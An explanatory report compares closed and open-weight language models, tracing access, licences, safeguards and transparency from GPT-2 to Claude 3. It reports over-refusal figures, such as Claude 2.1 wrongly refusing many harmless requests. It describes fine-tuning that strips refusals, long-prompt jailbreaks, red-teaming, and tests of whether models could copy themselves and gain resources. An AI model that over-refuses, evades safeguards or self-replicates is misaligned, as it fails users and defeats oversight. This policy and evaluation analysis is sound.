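# Closed and open-weight AI models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon, Meta and Mistral, and what openness means for safety

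## What separates a closed model from an open-weight one

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and Meta in the United States and Mistral in France built the best-known Western ones. GPT-4, Claude 3, Gemini, PaLM and Titan are closed models. The files that make up a closed model stay on servers that the developer or a partner controls, and other people use the model by sending requests over the internet. LLaMA and Mixtral are open-weight models. Meta and Mistral put the files online, so anyone with a large enough computer can copy and run them. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Mistral have each released models of both kinds, so the terms describe individual models rather than companies.

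The distinction matters for safety because a developer who keeps the files can monitor how people use the model, block some users and fix mistakes. A developer who publishes the files gives up most of that control but lets other people do things with the model that no hosted service allows.

### Weights, and how training produces them

The files consist mostly of weights. A language model is a neural network, made of simple processing units arranged in layers, and a weight is a number that gives the strength of the connection between two units. Most writers use "parameter" to mean the same thing. Training, rather than a programmer, sets the weights by repeatedly adjusting them to make the model's output a little better. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence to which more than 100 experts contributed, explains this process. Once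 training ends, the weights stay fixed and, together with a fairly short program for running them, determine how the model responds to any input.

Pre-training is the long and expensive part. The developer runs an enormous body of text, much of it from the internet, through the model and adjusts the weights so that the model predicts the text better. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and Bengio and colleagues estimate that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The result is a base model, which has learned a great deal about language and many facts but does not reliably answer questions or refuse them.

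During post-training, developers shape the model's behavior by giving it worked examples of good answers and rewarding outputs that human raters prefer or that a computer can check, such as the solution to a sum. They also train it to decline harmful requests. This refusal training adjusts the same billions of numbers that let the model conjugate French verbs, rather than adding a separate safety component to the files. Further training can change the model's tendency to refuse.

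Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples to change its behaviour or skills. A hospital might fine-tune a general model on radiology reports. A developer can use fine-tuning to teach a model to refuse harmful requests, and an outsider can use it to weaken those refusals. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), a report for a Brussels think tank, cites research in which users accidentally damaged a model's safety training and standard tests often missed the damage.

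Distillation trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. It doesn't require the teacher's weights, so a competitor who collects enough outputs can copy some of a model's abilities even if the company that owns it guards the weights well.

An API, or application programming interface, lets a program send requests to a model on someone else's servers and receive the replies. The chatbot on a shop's website is often a simple program that uses another company's model through an API. A model is usually one part of a larger software system. ChatGPT, for example, combines several models, such as GPT-5, with a chat window, web access and tools that process inputs and outputs.

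### Degrees of access

A developer can keep a model entirely in-house, as Google did with Flamingo, a model for images and text. Bengio and colleagues describe a range of less restrictive arrangements, each giving outsiders somewhat more access than the one before.

| Access | What an outsider can do | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| App only | Type requests into the developer's app or website | Midjourney v7, an image generator |
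| API | Send requests from their own programs | Claude 4 |
| API with fine-tuning | Have the provider train a variant on their own examples | GPT-5 |
| Weights, restrictive licence | Download, run and modify the model, within limits on use | Llama 4, Mistral Large 4 |
| Weights, permissive licence | The same, with few conditions | Mistral Large 3 |
| Weights, data and code | Also inspect the training and try to repeat it | OLMo |

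Customers who fine-tune through an API change a model's behaviour without holding its weights. The provider runs the training and can inspect the examples first, but this control is imperfect. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that several of the experiments in which fine-tuning undid a model's safeguards used this kind of API.

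A model can also move from one row to another. Mistral offered its flagship, Large 4, through a preview API on 6 October 2026 and published the weights on 29 October. In the three weeks between, it trained the model further, guided by customer feedback, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*. Giving access in steps like this is called staged release, and it is attractive for safety because the developer can still change its mind during the hosted phase.

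Mistral's two latest large models also show how licences differ. Mistral released Large 3 under Apache 2.0, a standard software licence that lets people use, change and sell the work with few conditions. For Large 4, it adapted MIT, another permissive licence, by adding a commercial limit. Cornelißen (2026), in *Mistral Large 4*, summarises the terms by saying that the model is free until the user starts selling model hosting.

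Licence restrictions protect a developer's business better than they prevent harm. A cloud company with lawyers and a reputation will probably respect them, but an anonymous user with a copy on a private machine has little reason to. Özcan and colleagues cite the allegation that Chinese military researchers used Meta's open-weight models even though the licence prohibited it. They conclude that the technical availability of the weights is a more pressing concern than the legal restrictions on them.

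### Why "open-weight" and not "open source"

Companies often describe any downloadable model as open source. The Open Source Initiative, a non-profit organisation, maintains the settled definition of that phrase for software, and in 2024 it published a counterpart for AI. Under version 1.0 of the AI definition, anyone must be free to use the system for any purpose without asking permission, study how it works, modify it, and share it with or without changes.

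Permission is of little use if the developer withholds what a person needs to exercise it, so the definition also requires the parameters, the complete source code used to train and run the system, and information about the data. The code must include whatever processed and filtered the training text. The information about the data must be detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system.

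Copyright or privacy law may stop a developer from sharing some of the text it trained a model on. The Open Source Initiative's definition therefore requires developers to share all the data they legally can, and to describe where the rest came from and how they selected, labelled and filtered it. The Decoder cites the view of Ayah Bdeir, who led AI strategy at Mozilla, that this goes well beyond what most AI companies offer. InfoQ (2024) reported that the definition prescribes no particular licensing mechanism for data and parameters, since the copyright questions around both remain unsettled.

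Most famous "open" models do not meet the standard. Slides from the OSPO Alliance (2025), a network for organisations that manage open-source software, name Llama, Mixtral and IBM's Granite as falling short and list OLMo and Amber among the examples of open-source AI. Llama falls short because Meta restricts how people may use it and supplies the code for running the model but not for training it. A permissive licence like that of Mistral Large 3 is not enough, because the definition also requires training code and information about the data, which most developers of downloadable models do not release. BLOOM, from the research collaboration BigScience, has public weights, data and code, but its licence limits what people may do with them.

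The missing pieces make little difference to misuse, because a person who wants to repurpose a model needs its weights and a program to run them, but not its training data. Their absence hinders researchers trying to establish why a model behaves as it does or what data it was trained on.

### One harmful request, two routes

Developers build some safeguards into a model's weights, mainly through refusal training. A hosted model also has provider-side safeguards, such as filters, monitoring, identity checks and account bans.

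Suppose someone wants help breaking into a hospital's computer network and turns to a closed model. They first need an account, and the provider can ask for a payment card or proof of identity and turn away anyone it has banned before. Their request then goes to the provider's servers, where an input filter, often a smaller model that classifies content, can block it before it reaches the main model. If the request gets through, the main model may refuse it. If the model answers, an output filter can block the answer.

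The provider can also log messages, which lets its staff find patterns that no single message would reveal, such as forty innocuous questions about one hospital's software from the same account. They can warn the user, suspend the account or ban it. When they discover a weakness in the safeguards, they can change the filters or replace the model for every user at once.

None of these layers is fully reliable. Bengio and colleagues report that attackers still succeed at a high rate, although developers have made their models harder to trick. But an attacker has to get past several layers, and each failed attempt may leave a record with the provider.

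When the same person downloads an open-weight model, the website that distributes the files, usually Hugging Face, can count the download, but after that the person's requests go only to their own machine. There is no account to check, and the only log is one the user chooses to keep. Some developers publish filters alongside their weights, which may be useful to an honest business, but Casper and colleagues point out that a user can trivially switch them off. The model may still refuse a request, which is the only check that remains from the hosted route. The user can keep trying to get past its refusals, because nobody counts the failed attempts or can ban them.

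A developer can therefore report a good refusal rate and still have limited protection. Mistral found that Large 4 declined an average of 96.6% of malicious cyber requests across three public test sets, the highest rate among the open models it compared. That figure describes the model as Mistral shipped it and does not measure tamper resistance, meaning how the model behaves after somebody deliberately retrains it. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a 2026 comparison of hacking ability by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that safeguards largely failed to impede the institute's testers in their work on recent open-weight models.

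Many people use open-weight models through a hosting company instead of downloading them. The company can filter and log requests and ban users, much as OpenAI or Anthropic can, but its control is weaker because a customer it turns away can go to another host or get the weights.

### What publication gives up, and what it gives

Casper and colleagues argue that open-weight models are hard to manage because people can modify them arbitrarily, use them without oversight, and spread them irreversibly. The hospital example illustrates the lack of oversight.

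Thousands of the text models in circulation are variants that people fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards. Casper and colleagues think that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any model's safeguards, so the realistic goal for a developer is to make harmful modification laborious. An open-weight model may also pass through several developers in several countries before it reaches a user, and if one developer introduces a flaw, it can be difficult to work out who is responsible for the harm.

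A developer can withdraw a closed model, but it cannot recall weights once others have downloaded them. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the closed model behind ChatGPT, and people outside the company found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. Later that year it published the weights of gpt-oss-120b, which was being downloaded from Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month when Casper and colleagues wrote about it. If a similar fault had turned up in that model, OpenAI could have released a corrected version but could not have made anyone switch to it. Other companies can also publish copies of an open-weight model. Unsloth, which makes software for running models, published its own compressed versions of Mistral Large 4, so deleting Mistral's files would not have removed the model from the internet.

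Bengio and colleagues think removing a model's files from the main platforms is a significant barrier to casual misuse. It does little against motivated people, who can find a copy elsewhere or may have already saved one.

The benefits of open weights come from the same properties. An organisation that runs a model on its own machines sends no data to the developer, which matters to a hospital with patient records or a ministry with secrets. It can also adapt the model to its own work. Bengio and colleagues mention minority languages, legal drafting and medical notes, and they add that groups that could never afford to train a model can build on one someone else paid for. The permanence that troubles safety teams also gives users stability, which AISI stresses, because the provider cannot alter or retire a model they already hold. Someone who has built a product on a closed model has to accept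 the provider's updates, including bad ones like the April 2025 update.

Some research also requires the weights. A chat window doesn't let scientists examine what happens inside a model as it produces an answer, and AISI's Model Transparency team depends on open-weight models for part of its work. The release of DeepSeek R1 in January 2025 let independent safety researchers study a model nearly as good as the best closed ones. Having more people examine a model also makes it more likely that someone will find its flaws, but doesn't guarantee it.

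The economic value of open-weight models is unclear. Özcan and colleagues found few studies of it, so they relied on an analogy with open-source software, which one econometric study projects will contribute about 2.2% to national GDPs in the long run. The analogy is loose because most open-weight models lack the licence terms and source materials that made open-source software easy to build on.

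### Who has a computer large enough

Anyone may download an open-weight model, but to run it at a useful speed the computer has to hold the weights in fast memory. A simple multiplication gives the minimum:

memory for the weights = number of parameters × bytes per parameter

Developers have commonly stored each parameter in two bytes. Quantisation, which rounds the numbers more coarsely, reduces this to one byte or half a byte but makes the model somewhat less accurate. LLaMA-65B, the largest of Meta's first LLaMA models, has 65 billion parameters. It needs about 130 gigabytes (GB) at two bytes per parameter and about 33 GB at half a byte.

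Recent models are far larger. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) lists 816 billion parameters for that model. Maier's *Le Chonk on the Scales* (2026) puts Mistral Large 4 at about 1.05 trillion. At one byte per parameter, Mistral Large 4 takes up about 1.1 terabytes, rounded up, and Unsloth's *Mistral Large 4* guide lists the same size.

| Model | Parameters | Two bytes | One byte | Half a byte |
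| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaMA-65B | 65 billion | 130 GB | 65 GB | 33 GB |
| Mistral Large 3 | 675 billion | 1,350 GB | 675 GB | 338 GB |
| Muse Spark Open | 816 billion | 1,632 GB | 816 GB | 408 GB |
| Mistral Large 4 | about 1.05 trillion | 2,100 GB | 1,050 GB | 525 GB |

Real requirements are somewhat higher, because the computer also needs room for the conversation in progress, and long documents take up more of it.

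The three newer models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters to produce each piece of text. Large 4 has 128 groups of parameters, called experts, and uses four of them at a time plus one that is always on, so about 49 billion parameters are active. This makes the model much faster and cheaper to run than its size suggests. It does not reduce the memory required, because the next piece of text may need different experts, so all of them have to stay in memory.

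At two bytes per parameter, LLaMA-65B needs two data-centre processors with 80 GB each. At half a byte, it fits on two high-end gaming cards, which a hobbyist might own. Mistral Large 3 needs one server of Nvidia H200 or B200 processors at one byte per parameter, or one server of older A100s or H100s at half a byte, according to Mistral. Stanciuc reports that the compressed version of Large 4 runs on four B200s or B300s. Most individuals cannot afford equipment of this sort, though a university department or a medium-sized company can.

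Larger models are starting to fit on desktop computers, though. Meta advertises Muse Spark Open for Apple's M5 Ultra Mac Studio, a desktop computer. Unsloth has compressed Large 4 to 223 GB, which fits on a Mac Studio with 256 GB of memory. Unsloth calls this a 1-bit version, although the file size implies about two bits per parameter. By Unsloth's own measurements, the compressed model keeps 91% of its top-1 accuracy, which counts only the model's first choice. Whether the loss matters will depend on the task, and small errors have more chances to add up over many steps. People who need the full model but cannot buy the hardware can rent a server by the hour, though a cloud company will then at least know who is paying.

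## 2019 to mid-2024: the closed models GPT-3, PaLM, GPT-4, Titan, Gemini and Claude 3

In early 2019, AI researchers normally published the models they trained. OpenAI, then a research laboratory with no commercial products, broke with this practice on 14 February, when it announced a language model called GPT-2 but declined to release it. It published the full model nine months later, after releasing a series of smaller versions. It has never published the weights of the next model, GPT-3. Google, Amazon and Anthropic also withheld the weights of the flagship models they developed through mid-2024.

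### GPT-2, published in four steps

GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters and could continue almost any opening sentence for a page or so, although it sometimes made mistakes such as describing fires burning under water. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI said it feared people would use the model to write misleading news, impersonate others, and mass-produce abuse, spam and phishing messages. So it withheld the model's weights, the training code and the dataset of 8 million web pages, and published a smaller model with 124 million parameters.

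OpenAI called this an experiment and admitted it was not sure the decision was right. It knew that other groups could build the same thing, but hoped to limit how many did so at first and to give researchers time to discuss when to publish such models. Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*, found that academics who worked on language processing reacted largely negatively. Some thought the model was nothing special, and some suspected OpenAI of seeking publicity.

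In May, OpenAI moved from withholding the model to what it called staged release, which MIT Technology Review described as a revision of its stance. OpenAI would publish the different sizes of the model one at a time, from smallest to largest, and look for harm after each release.

| Date in 2019 | Model published | What else OpenAI did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| February | 124 million parameters | Published a technical paper |
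| May | 355 million | Shared the two larger models privately with partners |
| August | 774 million | Published a legal agreement for sharing models |
| November | 1.5 billion | Published a program for detecting GPT-2's text |

OpenAI at first gave the two smaller sizes as 117 and 345 million and later corrected them.

The partners tested whether the fears were realistic. Researchers at Cornell University showed people news articles written by GPT-2, after a person had selected some of the samples as a propagandist might. OpenAI reported in August that 72% of one group judged the articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. By then, OpenAI had also spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2.

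Existing methods identified machine-written text with an accuracy in the low to mid-90s percent, but OpenAI thought a working system might need 99.9% or more because most text online is written by people. Suppose 100 of 10,000 posts on a website are machine-written, and a detector classifies 95% of each kind correctly. It would catch 95 of the machine-written posts but also flag 495 human ones, so about five out of six flags would be wrong. At 99.9% accuracy, it would flag about ten human posts.

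The November findings included evidence both for and against releasing the full GPT-2 model. In Cornell's survey, people gave the full model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter model and 6.07 for the 355-million one. The small increase over the 774-million model made OpenAI more inclined to release the full one. But terrorism researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies had fine-tuned GPT-2 on texts from four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism, and the resulting models could produce propaganda for each.

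OpenAI had seen no strong evidence that GPT-2 was being misused. It had found people discussing the model as a tool for spam and phishing, but no code or instructions for using it that way, and no cases of anyone doing so. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because people ran the published models on their own machines, where OpenAI could not see what they did, and the company acknowledged that it could not know of every threat. Even so, OpenAI later told a US government agency that the lack of significant observed misuse had given it the confidence to publish the full weights.

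Larger models from other developers had also appeared by November. OpenAI released the last version partly to give others a complete example of a staged release, so the process is weak evidence of what the company would have done if it had found serious harm halfway through. It could have stopped releasing larger versions, but it could not have taken back the 774-million-parameter model.

### GPT-3 and the move to an API

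GPT-3, which OpenAI described in May 2020, had 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2. OpenAI trained it on about 300 billion tokens, which are words or parts of words. GPT-3 could do a new task without fine-tuning if the user included a few examples in the request. In OpenAI's tests, people trying to tell GPT-3's short news articles from human ones were right about 52% of the time, barely better than guessing.

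In June 2020, OpenAI launched an API and gave three reasons for preferring it to publishing the weights (OpenAI, 2020). The first was that selling access would help pay for research, safety work and policy work. The second was that models of this size were so expensive to run that few organisations apart from larger companies could have used the weights. At two bytes per parameter, GPT-3 needs 350 GB of memory, which takes eleven of the 32 GB Nvidia V100 processors common in data centres then.

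OpenAI's third reason was that it could not predict how people would use the model, and an API let it change or withdraw access if an application turned out to be harmful. It considered this inherently safer than publishing a model and losing that option. The commercial and safety arguments favoured the same choice, so outsiders cannot easily tell how much each mattered.

OpenAI began with a private beta, open only to customers it had approved. It reviewed each customer's application before launch, asking who the users were, how open-ended the application was and how the customer planned to deal with misuse. It considered a tool that let anyone generate unlimited text from any prompt riskier than one that produced short outputs on a fixed topic with a person checking them. OpenAI said it would cut off customers who used the model for harassment, spam, radicalisation or astroturfing (faking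 a grassroots campaign).

OpenAI also restricted access for researchers. Its academic access programme had tens of thousands of applicants but initially accepted only a very limited number. Access also depended on commercial relationships. Later in 2020, OpenAI agreed to license GPT-3 to Microsoft for its own products, while everyone else continued to use the API. OpenAI dropped the API's waiting list in November 2021.

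The safety documentation for GPT-3 was modest by later standards. OpenAI discussed misuse and bias in the paper and published a short model card, a summary of what a model is for and where it fails.

### PaLM and PaLM 2

Google gave the public even less access to its largest language model. In April 2022 its researchers described PaLM, a model with 540 billion parameters trained on 780 billion tokens, but outsiders could not use it until nearly a year later.

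Google published a good deal about how it built PaLM. The model was dense, meaning it used all its parameters for every token. Google trained it on 6,144 of its own TPU v4 chips. Half of the training text came from social media conversations and about a quarter from filtered web pages, and the rest was mostly books, computer code and Wikipedia.

With those numbers, anyone can estimate the training effort. Processing a token during training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter, two to make the prediction and four to work out how to adjust the weights:

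training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

This estimate gives about 3 × 10²³ operations for GPT-3 and about 2.5 × 10²⁴ for PaLM, eight times as many. More training has generally produced more capable models, so outsiders can use the estimate to get a rough idea of what a model might be able to do before anyone has tested it.

PaLM scored 58% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, when the researchers gave it eight worked examples. The previous best was 55%, from a version of GPT-3 fine-tuned for the task and equipped with a calculator. The paper included a model card, a description of the dataset, and tests for toxic and biased output. The researchers found that PaLM reproduced stereotypes, such as linking Muslims with terrorism, and recommended further checks before anyone used it in a product.

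About a week before Google described PaLM, its sister company DeepMind published evidence that developers were making models too large for the amount of text they trained them on. DeepMind's Chinchilla model had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, or about 20 tokens per parameter. PaLM was trained on 1.4 tokens per parameter, and GPT-3 on 1.7.

In March 2023, Google began offering PaLM to selected developers through an API. Its successor, PaLM 2, followed in May and powered the chatbot Bard. Google said the largest PaLM 2 model was significantly smaller than PaLM but took more computing to train, which fits the Chinchilla result. Google offered PaLM 2 in four sizes, from Gecko, small enough for a phone, to Unicorn, but did not disclose their parameter counts, although it had published PaLM's 13 months earlier.

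### GPT-4 and its system card

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, between the two PaLM releases, and set a new pattern for what a developer could leave out. Its technical report did not give the model's size, hardware, training computation or training method, or explain how the dataset was built, so readers could not apply the formula above to GPT-4. OpenAI cited competition and the safety implications of large models as its reasons. It did disclose that GPT-4 accepted text and images, was a transformer (the neural network design behind nearly all language models since 2018), and had been trained on public and licensed data and then on human feedback. Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2023), in *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, cited GPT-4 as an example of systems that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to build.

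People could use GPT-4 through a paid ChatGPT subscription or, after joining a waiting list, through the API. It scored 86.4% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, compared with 70% for GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT. OpenAI also reported that it passed a simulated bar exam with a score around the top 10% of test takers. Eric Martínez, a researcher at MIT, re-examined that claim in 2024. Because the exam score was public, he could compare it with a different group of test takers, and he estimated that GPT-4 had done better than about 62% of people taking the exam for the first time.

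GPT-4's system card was a more substantial safety document than OpenAI had published for any earlier model. OpenAI finished the initial training in August 2022 and brought in more than 50 outside experts in fields such as cybersecurity, biological risk and international security. They tried to make the model behave badly, a practice called red-teaming. OpenAI included some of their prompts in the card, with answers from an early version and the launch version. In many cases, the launch version refused to give harmful help that the early version had given.

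Most of the difference came from post-training. OpenAI gave a copy of GPT-4 written rules and used it to judge the answers of the model in training. OpenAI rewarded the model for refusing harmful requests and for answering harmless ones, since a model that refuses everything is safe but useless. The early answers suggest that the model still had the underlying ability, which is a reason to keep the weights of such a model private.

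According to OpenAI, GPT-4 responded to requests for disallowed content 82% less often than GPT-3.5 and followed OpenAI's policies on sensitive requests, such as those about medicine or self-harm, 29% more often. On a public set of prompts designed to draw out toxic language, GPT-4 produced toxic text 0.73% of the time, compared with 6.48% for GPT-3.5. OpenAI warned that users could still get around the refusals.

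The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, tested whether early versions of GPT-4 could copy themselves to new servers and acquire resources without human help. It found them ineffective in preliminary experiments, but it did not test the final version and could not fine-tune the model for the task. OpenAI decided who tested GPT-4, for how long and with what access, which was normal but open to obvious criticism.

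### Titan, with a legal promise attached

Amazon approached the market as a cloud provider selling to businesses. In April 2023 it announced Titan, its own family of models, and Bedrock, a service that lets customers use models from several companies. Amazon did not publish Titan's weights, its parameter counts or the amount of computation used to train it.

Amazon's Titan family had three main kinds of model. Titan Text wrote and summarised text. Its Lite and Express versions came out in November 2023, and Premier followed in May 2024. Titan Embeddings turned a passage into a list of 1,536 numbers. Passages with similar meanings got similar lists, which helped companies search their documents. Titan Image Generator made pictures from descriptions. Customers could fine-tune some of the models on Bedrock without receiving the weights. Titan had no well-known result to compare with GPT-4's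 exam scores, and Amazon promoted it more for price and convenience.

Amazon published AI service cards, which describe a model's intended uses and limitations and give some test results. It also added an invisible watermark to every image from Titan Image Generator, and later offered a tool to check for it. Watermarking avoids part of the detection problem OpenAI had with GPT-2, because the developer marks the output when the model creates it instead of guessing afterwards whether the model made it. Amazon's watermark works only for Titan's images. Watermarking is also much easier to enforce on a hosted model, because someone running an image generator on their own machine can usually remove the step that adds the mark.

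Amazon also promised to indemnify customers, defending them if a third party claimed that the output of a generally available Titan model infringed copyright. A bank considering a chatbot might value this more than a benchmark score. The indemnity protects the customer from a lawsuit, but it does not show whether Amazon had the right to use its training data, which the company did not disclose in detail.

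### Gemini 1.0 and 1.5

Google replaced PaLM 2 with Gemini in December 2023. Gemini 1.0 came in three sizes: Ultra for the hardest tasks, Pro for general use and Nano for phones. Google trained the models on text, images, audio and video together. It put Pro into Bard at once and offered it to developers through an API a week later. Ultra followed in February 2024, after more safety testing. Google gave parameter counts only for Nano.

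Google announced that Ultra had scored 90.0% on MMLU, making it the first model to beat human experts, whose score Google put at 89.8%. The researchers had Ultra produce 32 reasoned answers to each question and took the majority answer when enough of them agreed. With the same method, GPT-4 scored 87.3%. Google's technical report also gave scores for the usual method, in which the model sees five examples and answers once. Ultra scored 83.7% this way, below both GPT-4's 86.4% and the human experts' score.

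Google introduced Gemini 1.5 Pro, a mixture-of-experts model, in February 2024 and said it performed about as well as Ultra but took less computing to train. Its main advance was a longer context window, the amount of material a model can take into account at once. The standard limit was 128,000 tokens, but a small group of customers could use a million, or roughly 700,000 words. In research tests with up to 10 million tokens, the model found a hidden piece of information more than 99% of the time.

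In another test, researchers gave 1.5 Pro a grammar book, a dictionary and some example sentences for Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers. It then translated from English into Kalamang about as well as a person who had studied the same materials. Long contexts also created a safety risk. Anthropic reported in April 2024 that very long prompts could overcome the refusals of its own and other companies' models, and that the attack worked better as the prompts grew longer.

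Google included model cards and safety tests in its Gemini technical reports. In March 2024 its researchers published separate tests of whether the 1.0 models could manipulate people, attack computer systems, spread without human control or reason about themselves. The researchers found no strong dangerous capabilities but some early warning signs.

Google put Nano on its Pixel 8 Pro phone, so the weights of this closed model were on customers' devices and not just on Google's servers. Nano had versions with 1.8 and 3.25 billion parameters, which Google distilled from larger Gemini models and stored at half a byte per parameter. By the formula in the previous section, they need about 0.9 and 1.6 GB. Software locks and legal terms kept Nano closed. Google did not publish the weights for general download or license people to modify them, and other apps could reach the model only through Android's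 system software. Google could not monitor requests handled entirely on the phone as it could requests to Ultra, and the risk was limited mainly by the model's small size.

### Claude 3

Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, released the largest Claude 3 model, Opus, and the mid-sized Sonnet on 4 March 2024. Haiku, the smallest and cheapest, came out nine days later. Users could access the models through Anthropic's app and API, and businesses could also use them through Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud. All three accepted text and images and could take in 200,000 tokens. Opus scored 86.8% on MMLU, slightly above GPT-4's original result, and about 50% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions that are hard to answer even with a search engine.

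Anthropic did not disclose the Claude 3 models' parameter counts or how much text they were trained on. It described the sources in general terms: public web pages up to August 2023, data from other companies and paid workers, and text it had generated itself. It said it had not trained the models on its customers' prompts or Claude's replies to them.

Unlike the documents for the earlier families, the Claude 3 model card included a safety level that determines which protections a model needs. Under its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, Anthropic assigns each model an AI Safety Level, or ASL, loosely based on the levels laboratories use for dangerous germs. ASL-2 covers models that show early signs of dangerous abilities but give little practical help beyond what a search engine offers. ASL-3 covers models that substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse or can act independently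 to a limited degree. These models require stronger safeguards and better protection against theft of their weights.

Anthropic put all the Claude 3 models at ASL-2. It tested whether Opus could help with biological weapons, hack, or operate and copy itself without human help. The tests used a version that refused less often than the public one, which made them more informative because refusals can hide abilities. On the test of independent action, the model failed at least three of the five tasks, even when Anthropic's staff tried to improve its performance, but it made partial progress on some.

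Anthropic also tried to make Claude 3 refuse fewer harmless requests. On a public set of requests that only sound dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a computer process, Claude 2.1 wrongly refused 35.1%, while Claude 3 Opus refused 9%.

Anthropic's ASL system lets outsiders see which test results should trigger which precautions, so they can notice if the company later changes its rules. But Anthropic wrote the thresholds, ran most of the tests and decided whether its own model had passed.

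### What outsiders could check

By 2024, the developers of closed models were publishing longer safety documents but fewer facts about the models. Critics objected that nobody else could verify most of the claims in these documents. Anyone with an API account could send GPT-4 a thousand harmful requests and count the refusals, and Google had used the API to run its own comparisons with GPT-4. But outsiders could not examine the training data, check whether it included a test's questions, repeat the training, or test the early version that OpenAI had used for comparison. A company could also change a hosted model between a researcher's experiments.

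*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a report led from Stanford University, had proposed as a partial remedy that independent auditors examine proprietary models during a staged release and that a neutral board choose who gets early access. If the company chooses, auditors may worry that they will lose access next time if they report an unflattering finding. The red-teaming of GPT-4 did not follow this proposal, since OpenAI selected the participants.

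In October 2023, Bommasani and Klyman's group tried to measure how much companies disclosed. Their Foundation Model Transparency Index applies 100 yes-or-no indicators to each company's flagship model. (A foundation model is a large general-purpose model that people adapt to many uses.) The indicators cover the data, labour and computing used to build the model, the model itself and its risks, and its distribution and use. A company gets one point for each indicator on which it has made enough information public. The researchers let the ten companies contest their scores before publication, and eight did.

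The average score on the 2023 Foundation Model Transparency Index was 37 out of 100. Meta scored highest, with 54 for the downloadable Llama 2, and Amazon scored lowest, with 12 for Titan Text, which was still in preview. Fortune (2023) concluded that every developer had failed.

GPT-4 got full marks for disclosures about its capabilities but only 20% for data and 14% for computing. Claude 2 and Titan Text scored zero on both data and computing. Bommasani and colleagues also found that no developer provided a third-party or externally reproducible assessment of how well its safeguards worked. Such an assessment would have tested claims like the 82% figure in OpenAI's report.

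The three developers with open weights averaged 53% on the indicators for data, labour and computing, while the closed ones averaged 9%. On distribution and use, the gap was only 49% to 43%. Closed developers see far more of how people use their models, but they did not disclose much more about it. None of the ten companies reported which market sectors or regions its model affected.

Scores rose in the second edition, in May 2024, when the researchers asked companies to submit reports and many disclosed new information. They fell in the most recent edition, in December 2025.

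| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 |
| Mistral | Not scored | 55 | 18 |
| Average of all companies scored | 37 | 58 | 41 |

Part of the latest fall in scores comes from changes to the index itself. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) made several indicators stricter, and 55 of the 100 were entirely new. Anthropic and Mistral also stopped submitting their own reports, so the researchers searched for the information themselves. Companies that take part can clarify or add to what they have disclosed, which raises their scores, so the index measures effort as well as openness. Participation did drop, however, from 14 of the 19 companies that the researchers approached in 2024 to 7 of 23 in 2025.

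Some of the decline is real. According to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), Meta released no technical report for Llama 4, and Google was so late with its documents for Gemini 2.5 that British lawmakers questioned whether it had kept its public commitments. It has also become common to withhold a model's size and design, as OpenAI did with GPT-4. Amazon, Google, Mistral and OpenAI all scored zero in 2025 on basic information about the model, a category that includes both.

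Safety claims remained hard to verify. Wan and colleagues found that only four of the 13 companies tested their models for risks before release and published the results at release. OpenAI and Anthropic were among the four. Only IBM gave outsiders the code and prompts needed to repeat its risk tests, and no company did this for tests of its safeguards. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it used to advertise its model's abilities.

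Companies have reasons to withhold information, since copyright holders are suing several of them over training data and details about computing could help competitors. IBM's score of 95, the highest so far, shows that a commercial developer can disclose almost everything on the list. But it is a weaker precedent for OpenAI or Google, because IBM estimated the cost of its Granite 3 8B model at $10 million and was not competing to build the most capable system.

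Publishing the weights does not guarantee a high score either. In the 2025 edition, IBM and AI21 Labs, an Israeli company that also releases weights, averaged about 80 points, while Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta, whose open-weight models were far better known, averaged about 30. Outsiders can repeat a refusal test on a downloaded model knowing that the version will not change, but they cannot learn from the weights which risks the developer found before release.

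The closed families up to mid-2024 compare as follows. None of their developers published the weights.

| Model | First release or announcement | Parameters | Training text | How outsiders could use it | Main safety document |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 175 billion | About 300 billion tokens | API, at first with approval | Section of the paper, short model card |
| PaLM | April 2022 | 540 billion | 780 billion tokens | No access until March 2023, then API for selected developers | Bias and toxicity tests, model card |
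| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | ChatGPT, API | System card |
| Titan Text | April 2023 | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Amazon Bedrock | AI service cards |
| PaLM 2 | May 2023 | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Bard, API | Technical report with model card |
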